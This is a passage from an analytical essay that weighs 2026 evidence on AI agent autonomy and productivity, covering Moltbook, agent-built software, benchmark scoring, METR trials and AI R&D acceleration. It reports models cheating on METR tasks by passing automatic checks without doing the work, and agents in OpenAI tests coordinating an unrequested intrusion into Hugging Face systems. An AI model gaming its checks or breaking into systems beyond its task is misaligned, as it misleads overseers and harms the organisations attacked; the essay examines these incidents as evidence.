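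Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six themes that had made the news. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range, but Li counts it as human-driven because such posts became seven times rarer after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents. "My human", the agents' phrase for their owners, echoed instructions that Moltbook gave every agent. The origin of the talk about secret languages was unclear. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

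The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Li could classify only four of the six first authors by rhythm. Since 15.3 percent of classified accounts count as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847^4 = 0.51). The drop after the outage is also weak evidence, because "my human" became nearly four times rarer, a steeper fall than for consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency, yet Li attributes that phrase to the platform and not to owners. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* reports that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism says it happened "while I slept". Nobody can check either that statement or Li's classification of the account.

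### Whether posting rhythm reveals a human hand

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-driven to check the method against, so the main test is the same outage. Li reports that when Moltbook came back, human-influenced accounts returned first and made up 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. Li contradicts this when explaining why the share of autonomous accounts rose over the following days, writing that those accounts resumed posting before human operators did. The length of the outage is also in doubt, because Li gives it as 44 hours but puts its start and end about 68 hours apart. Two other possible signs of human influence, the wording of the posts and the owners' profiles, were unrelated to the posting rhythm.

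A more basic problem is that an unattended agent may post irregularly. Suppose an agent checks the site at fixed intervals and posts at each check with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The gaps between its posts then have a CoV of √(1 − p). If p is 1/4, the CoV is 0.87, which Li would call unclear. Only an agent with p above 3/4 would usually fall below 0.5 and count as autonomous.

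Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, partway through Li's two weeks, from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) established this from archived copies of the files. An agent that posted automatically at every check, with eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have a CoV of 1.2, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

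Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their 40-day study. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes. The busiest account's typical gap was 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li left comments out because agents can respond to a mention immediately. The two results don't directly conflict, but irregular timing doesn't prove that a person prompted each action.

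*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), which covers almost the same dates as Li's data, estimates that 15 to 20 percent of active posters had some human steering and that most were fully autonomous. This estimate is based on posting patterns and on what owners disclosed in profiles, and is no better verified than Li's figures. The share of active accounts that people steered could therefore be about a sixth or more than half.

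Both estimates concern who triggered a post, which is only one part of autonomy. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules, so an agent can post unprompted on a subject its owner chose beforehand. The platform's instructions had a large effect too. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote them and told agents not to post just because it had been a while. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48 percent, though they had only a few days of data after the change.

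*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that the site was "more puppetry than autonomy". The verdict is fair about who made the choices, since owners and the platform made most of them. But puppetry also implies that a person controls each action, and nobody has shown that a person was behind most of the ordinary posts.

Astral Codex Ten suggests two tests that don't depend on knowing who triggered a post. The first is whether the post has real causes. If an agent complains about an annoying job on a cryptocurrency site, it should actually have such a job and complain more when the job goes badly. The second is whether the post has real effects. If a religion on Moltbook forbids using tools on the Sabbath, its members should stop using tools in their ordinary work that day. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and wrote that it used to spend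 weeks debating software designs. No agent could have done that, so the post fails the first test.

### A browser, a compiler and a port

Software demonstrations are easier to check than forum posts, because other people can run the program. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, announced that hundreds of agents had built a web browser and written over a million lines of code. According to Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

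The announcement did poorly on the last question in the list. According to emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), Cursor had provided no working version, build instructions or reproducible demonstration. Hacker News commenter nindalf disputed the chief executive's description of the browser's engine as "from-scratch", because the project's listed components included existing libraries for reading web pages and running JavaScript. The list shows that the agents had help from human-written code, but not how much that code contributed.

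Willison found the same failing checks and missing instructions. Cursor then fixed them, and he got a working browser window on his own computer. When he interviewed Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, the pages they opened were usable but slow. Willison reports that JavaScript was off because one of the agents had disabled it while work on that part continued. Lin had chosen the goal, but an agent made this real planning decision. The critics were right about the announcement, but the program was still a browser, though unfinished. Its line count is a poor measure of what the agents achieved, given Karpathy's complaint that agents write far too much code.

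Anthropic published much more information about its demonstration. In February, its researcher Nicholas Carlini published a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

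Carlini chose the goal and put most of his effort into the tests and the harness, since agents will solve the wrong problem if the check is faulty. He also stepped in when the agents reached Linux, where they all hit the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. He changed the harness so that GCC, a compiler people have developed since the 1980s, handled most of the files and each agent could look for bugs in a different part. The agents did nearly all of the programming, but they relied on Carlini to work out how they could continue and on GCC for correct results to compare with their own.

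He listed the compiler's weaknesses himself. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with every optimisation switched off. Users soon reported that on some machines it could not compile even a beginner's program that prints "Hello, world", because it failed to find standard files. Critics also objected that, although the model had no internet access, it must have seen the code of many compilers in training.

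Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and that comparison is the most useful part of his account for dating a turning point. By his account, the models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not handle big real programs, and Opus 4.6 got further. Unlike Karpathy's dashboard story, this comparison is evidence of a real improvement in November 2025, followed by another in February. However, it is one researcher's summary and gives no success rates.

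The third project was larger still. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In July 2026, agents rewrote it in Rust while keeping its behaviour the same. The rewrite comprised 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is about 34 lines a minute, day and night. Nobody can review code at that speed for 11 days, so automatic tests and other agents must have done nearly all of the detailed checking.

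A port is unusually well suited to this. The old program defines what the new one should do, and most of Bun's tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs, so they can run against either version. The agents therefore did an enormous amount of work but had few decisions to make about what to build. Passing the tests doesn't show that people can maintain half a million lines of code that none of them has read, and tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

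The three projects are much stronger evidence than the first demonstrations of Auto-GPT and Devin, because they produced large programs that other people can examine. But all three reproduce a type of program that already exists, with published standards, test collections or an earlier version to define success. They provide little evidence about work where people disagree on what a good result is.

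### How scoring rules change the headline

Even on a benchmark, where the task and the check are the same for every model, the harness can differ. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published both scores on the same day. The lower score came from its standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. For the higher score, ARC Prize used a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material a model can take into account at one time.

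ARC Prize uses the 62.7 percent score to compare models, which makes sense because every model then runs in the same harness. The 99.9 percent score shows what OpenAI's complete system can do. The 37-point gap between the two comes from the harness, not from progress over time. But the best model scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March, so even the lower score is a large improvement in six months.

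The scoring rule made an even larger difference to METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model cheated by passing the automatic check without doing the task as intended. The 50 percent horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these runs as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task 20 times, solves it honestly eight times, fails six times and cheats six times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the cheating runs are excluded and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50 percent horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon greatly. METR also considers values above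 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are little more than extrapolations.

For an employer, counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule, and may even be too lenient, because a failure that looks like a success takes more work to find. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in its other runs, which seems optimistic if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well a model can get past a check. That matters to people who worry about controlling such systems, but it is a poor measure of how much useful work they can do.

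### The disputed enzyme discovery

Credit is harder to assign in science, where a model may start from other people's unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts may be true, because "helped" can cover anything from a small suggestion to the decisive idea. If the group's findings already identified the system and explained what it does, Claude may have added little. If the findings were only puzzling observations, Claude may have supplied the explanation. A complete record of what the researchers gave Claude, and when, would settle much of the dispute. Someone could also test how often the model reaches the same result from the published literature alone,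 without the group's findings.

### Acting without being asked

So far, closer checks have mostly found more human involvement than the headlines suggested. But in 2026 agents also took consequential actions that nobody had asked for. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.

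"Puppetry" is a bad description of this attack, because people set the original tasks but did not choose or organise the intrusion. The attack also passes Astral Codex Ten's test of real effects, which most of Moltbook fails, whatever one thinks of the agents' messages to each other.

Grinbaum describes how the agents' cooperation grew out of thousands of small exchanges, with no founding agreement or single leader. Within days, press reports were describing a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum argues that people retell a gradual process as a founding event because the full record is too large to understand. The same habit could make a year of gradual improvement in coding agents look like an event in December.

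These incidents also show why autonomy and reliability need separate measures. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can complete from start to finish above a chosen success rate. This definition is useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but it treats autonomy as a kind of reliability. It leaves out the intrusion at Hugging Face because nobody had set that task. The agents in July had a lot of autonomy if we measure it by how much they did without a person, and they used it for something their owners didn't want.

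The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out long, complicated plans without human direction, but poor evidence that anyone can safely leave an agent alone with a job. Greater autonomy can make an agent less useful, because an agent that may do things nobody asked for needs closer supervision, which raises its usefulness threshold.

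## Looking for the change in work, output and revenue

If coding agents crossed a usefulness threshold in the winter of 2025, records since then should show programmers finishing work sooner, companies shipping more software, and customers paying for it. Testimony is weaker evidence, because someone who says an agent saved time has to estimate how long the job would have taken without it. Karpathy knows that his agent spent 30 minutes on the dashboard, but he is guessing that he would otherwise have needed a weekend.

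### METR's two trials

A randomised trial from the first half of 2025 showed how wrong such guesses can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

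change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, so a task that would take 100 minutes without it took 119. The developers had expected such a task to take 76 minutes with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61.

The slowdown result is out of date, because it concerns models released well before Opus 4.5. It was also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and they worked on projects averaging over a million lines, where the delegation rule implies that using an agent is unlikely to be worthwhile. The developers' mistaken belief about their speed remains more relevant, since Woolf and Willison judged their own speed in much the same way. An error of 39 percentage points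 can make a small slowdown feel like a speedup, but it is far too small to explain a weekend's work shrinking to half an hour.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4 percent, and the interval ran from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change since the first trial is harder to dismiss. If the two trials were independent, a gap as large as the one between 19 percent slower and 18 percent faster would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. (This is a rough calculation, not METR's, and the first figure covers all 16 developers.)

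METR thinks the second trial understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer holds back three of the five that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 14 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the rules.

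This explanation assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Still, they are unlikely to misjudge a difference as large as two hours versus 20. Another problem was that some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long the task had taken. One developer also finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

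METR concludes that a speed-up is likely but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much larger it has become. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the data suggest "material acceleration". The more cautious wording fits the intervals better. METR gives one figure per group of developers for the whole period since August, so the trial can't show whether anything changed in November.

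### Speed and value

Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate what people gain from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median for value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

One reason for the difference is that people do more of a task when it takes less time. A researcher who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but gains little if the dashboard was worth only an hour of their time. In a passage that Willison quotes, Paul Ford says he used Claude Code to clean up a friend's large data set, a job for which he would once have charged $350,000. That figure raises the same problem, because it reflects what the labour used to cost, and the friend might have paid far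 less for the result.

Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the slowdown METR measured that spring, although the groups and measures differed. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could check public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

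### More code at one company

Company records don't depend on people's memories. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

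AI may not have caused all of that rise. To estimate its effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a new user goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.25 (30/24), not 1.5. Their main estimate for April 2026 is a factor of 1.46. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest was associated with accumulated use.

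The estimated size of this effect depends a good deal on the method. In the stricter of the two main models, the average gain over all the months after adoption is 22 percent. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly count part of AI's growing effect as a general trend. That is plausible, but the data can't settle it because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

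A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so that doesn't seem to have happened. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones AI had introduced.

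The company is close to a best case for gains from AI, because it put no limit on AI spending and much of its code was recent. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. This supports Osmani's suggestion that AI helps more with new projects than with old code.

Managers gained most, at 86 percent, probably because many had been writing little code. Willison noticed a similar change in Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, whose public code contributions rose sharply from December. In March, Lütke used an agent to run about 120 experiments on a program Shopify uses to build web pages, and the program became 53 percent faster on its benchmark. The project had 974 automated tests, so the agent could check every attempt.

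### Who reads the extra code

The company in He and colleagues' study produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 percent.

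Code changes written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to a merge, after adjusting for size, as expected if writing code becomes faster and reviewing it doesn't. The company kept up its pace largely by merging more code without human review.

Whether this matters depends on how much the old reviews achieved. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. Companies disagree about how much code people should review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, while others want people involved in every review.

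### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the later steps for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work while a developer supervises; and agents that work alone and hand back a pull request. The table gives the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version for users.

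| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 66 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not applicable |

The study's best-known result is that coding activity rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. These figures are the sums of the rows for commits and releases. Each sum adds the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 to the effects of agents on people who adopted them in 2025, which Demirer and colleagues estimated separately.

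They are also averages of individual percentages, which give occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but the total rises by only 11 percent. Among the most active quarter of developers, supervised agents raised commits by 62 percent rather than 109. The total amount of code therefore probably rose by well under 180 percent.

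The gap between code and releases is still large, and Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage combines material from the stage before with human work such as checking and deciding. If the material grows by a factor G and the human work stays the same, the stage's output grows by

[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the material it receives, and σ measures how easily more material can replace human work. When σ is near zero, extra code is useless without extra checking. Demirer and colleagues found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, which makes ρ = −3.

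With these values, 3.28 times as many lines of code lead to 1.54 times as many edited files and, four stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. The measured factors were 1.51 and 1.10. Even if G were infinite, edited files would grow by a factor of only 1.59, and releases would still rise by about 9 percent. In this model, further increases in code output would add almost no finished software unless the later stages also sped up.

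Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to match these results, so the close fit is not independent evidence. They also describe the model as highly stylised, since in reality a developer who spends less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Supervised agents did better than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code, which suggests they help with some of the later work too.

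### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores, using separate data that can't be traced to the same developers. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, and Google's store for Android phones recovered somewhat after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores.

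A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not match people's tastes better either. That goes too far, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If the number of new apps doubles while that share falls from 21 to 14 percent, a third more apps find an audience.

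Downloads also miss some of the software that agents make possible. Willison quotes Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes software for theatres and had distrusted AI for two years. Ashworth used Claude Code to build a lighting program in a few days. Its audience is three people, so he could never have justified writing it by hand. Such a program may be very useful to them, but it won't affect any store's totals. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

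The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test because it covers whole jobs. But its result of 2.5 percent came before Opus 4.5, so it is only a baseline for the winter's claim.

The gap between code and releases could close over time in two ways. Agents could take over more of the later stages, as they have begun to do with pull requests and reviews, or companies could reorganise their work around them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain reached a factor of two only after about nine months of use per developer, so short studies may miss much of the effect. Demirer and colleagues' developer data end in December 2025 and their store data in early 2026. But even perfect agents would not give people more time to use apps, so the number of releases could catch up with the amount of code while total downloads stay flat.

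### Whether output jumped in November

These records can also help to date the change. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent, and it rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. This timing is consistent with Fowler's view, but the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use, because the company was also rapidly expanding its use of AI in those months. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

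Demirer and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a change in November. They followed the output through 2025 of developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release that February. The gain in output fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 replaced them. Learning should produce a more gradual rise, and these developers had already practised for nine months. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete did not change during the study. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the rise more to better models than to growing skill.

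This is the best evidence in these records that something happened in late November, and it doesn't rely on anybody's memory. The data on the matched developers also cover the same weeks of the previous year, so seasonal changes shouldn't distort the result much. But the data end on 22 December, only four weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, and new tools cause bursts of experimentation. In the first week after developers adopted a supervised agent, their commits rose by 259 percent, more than twice the later level. A new model could cause a smaller burst of the same kind. It would take several more months of data on the same people to show whether the rise lasted.

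Activity across GitHub points to an earlier date. Merged pull requests and new projects both departed from their previous trends around early 2025, when the first widely used coding agents appeared. Agents may have begun to affect programming then, and Opus 4.5 may have made them considerably more useful to people who already had them.

### What revenue can show

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it grew at a rate that would multiply it by eight over a full year.

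Todd points out that the growth of combined revenue can accelerate without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of the total.

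This doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic itself sped up. Todd puts its growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 81 times, which means revenue tripled in three months. At its usual tenfold a year, revenue would have grown about 1.8 times in that quarter. Annual rates based on a single quarter exaggerate small differences, though. Growth of 2.5 times in the quarter would have given an annual rate of 39 times. Todd doubts that Anthropic could keep up such a pace, because there aren't enough chips. Rental prices for AI chips support his account of strong demand. They had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but they rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote.

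Revenue shows that customers are using agents much more, but it measures their costs rather than their output. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose roughly 12-fold. Part of this increase came from developers switching from Cursor, because the figures exclude Cursor's costs. Even so, a supplier's sales can grow many times faster than its customers' output.

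Some workers also use AI because their employers require it. He and colleagues note that Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted the tools. AI revenue from such companies partly reflects what their managers believe about AI, and reading Karpathy and Shumer may have influenced those beliefs.

Later in 2026, Willison argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had found "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough customers want and will pay for. He cited rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter and stories of companies surprised by the size of their AI bills. The surprise weakens his argument a little, because a company that didn't expect a bill hasn't yet decided that the product is worth the price. Whether the company keeps paying the next year is better evidence. Audited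 accounts would also be better than rumours, since they show whether customers' payments cover the cost of running the models. If an AI company sells below cost, rapid growth may only show that customers want the product at that price.

### Why slow adoption settles little

AI agents could have changed in kind without a visible effect on the whole economy yet, though sceptics sometimes argue otherwise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at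 a similarly gradual pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI already spreads faster than the comparison with electrification suggests. People can use a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to rebuild anything, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. The company in He et al. gives some support to both sides. Even with unlimited tools and a public deadline, it took ten months to approach its target, which is slow for software but extremely fast compared with electrification.

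If adoption is slow, the lack of a visible economic effect is weak evidence about what agents can do. Suppose that a real shift in ability has a 20 percent chance of producing a visible rise in national productivity within a year, and that without a shift there is a 10 percent chance of a similar rise for other reasons. Someone who thought a real shift was 50 percent likely and then sees no rise that year should lower that estimate only to 47 percent. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can explain why a large change in ability might leave few traces in the economy, but it can't show that no such change took place.

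Adoption surveys can also miss large increases in how much a firm uses AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The company that He and colleagues studied could have answered yes both in February 2025, when some of its developers were using Cursor, and in April 2026, when AI wrote about nine in ten of its pull requests.

Many things besides AI affect employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the American jobs most exposed to AI, including programming. It found that their employment had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. That may well be an effect of AI, but the decline began when nobody had a useful coding agent, three years before the winter that Karpathy wrote about. Interest rates had also risen sharply,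 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Employers may also stop hiring juniors because they expect agents to replace them, in which case jobs would disappear before the agents could do the work.

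## Testing the claim that AI is speeding up its own development

AI laboratories should feel the effect of coding agents before most other employers, because their staff get the newest models first and much of their research is programming. They can also use their product to help build its successor. Popular writing often reduces this to a single claim, that AI is now building AI, as Shumer did when he quoted OpenAI on a model that helped to create itself. That can mean at least three different things:

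- AI writes much of the laboratory's code. Records of who or what wrote each merged change can show this.
- AI makes the laboratory's research faster. To show this, somebody has to measure progress against a fixed earlier period, and then show that AI caused the increase and not, for example, extra computing or staff.
- AI improves itself without people. An agent would have to choose the research questions, run the experiments and produce a better model with nobody steering it. The better model would then have to do the same in less time.

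A laboratory could let agents write all its code and still wait as long for its experiments to finish. It could also double the pace of its research while people still make every important decision.

### From code to research

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to figures Anthropic published, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges, and a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code as a few years ago. No outsider has audited these figures, and Anthropic released them days after it filed to go public. The 80 percent figure is believable, though, because AI wrote about nine in ten pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

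The eightfold increase is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes the caveat that it is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion and not METR's, tried to work out how much research the extra code could represent. (He had Claude check the mathematics, but no second person.) His simplest model is

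research output = C^a × N^(1 − a)

C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher does, and a is the share of working time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets a at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding had taken a third of the time instead, output would only double.

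Researchers might also shift time between coding and other work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, they will spend less time coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a speed-up of four or five times is enough. Kwa finds that the overall gain stays within about 3 percent of 2.8 across this range, because the two effects happen to almost cancel when the increase in code is near e², or 7.4.

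All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per finished task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output to 2.1-fold. Researchers may also use AI to write code that contributes little to progress and that they wouldn't have written by hand. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, thinks the increase in "real code" could be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the gain in research output only 1.6-fold. Kwa still considers a gain of about 2.5-fold a reasonable central estimate, and the code count alone can't show who is right.

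The timing is more informative. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Agents probably didn't start writing three times as much code for the same work within half a year, so some of this rise must reflect more work being done. The rise fits a change around the winter that Karpathy wrote about, although Anthropic's staff were already using models that he didn't have.

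Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if researchers become 2.8 times as productive with the same computing power, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone would require them to become 3.5 times as productive.

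Anthropic's test of how well its models speed up training code has a similar limitation. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If such code accounts for half the time an experiment takes, even an infinite speed-up would only halve the total time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

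To measure the pace of research directly, METR needed data that only Anthropic has. Its team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcounts, code records and staff surveys, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which includes long quotations.

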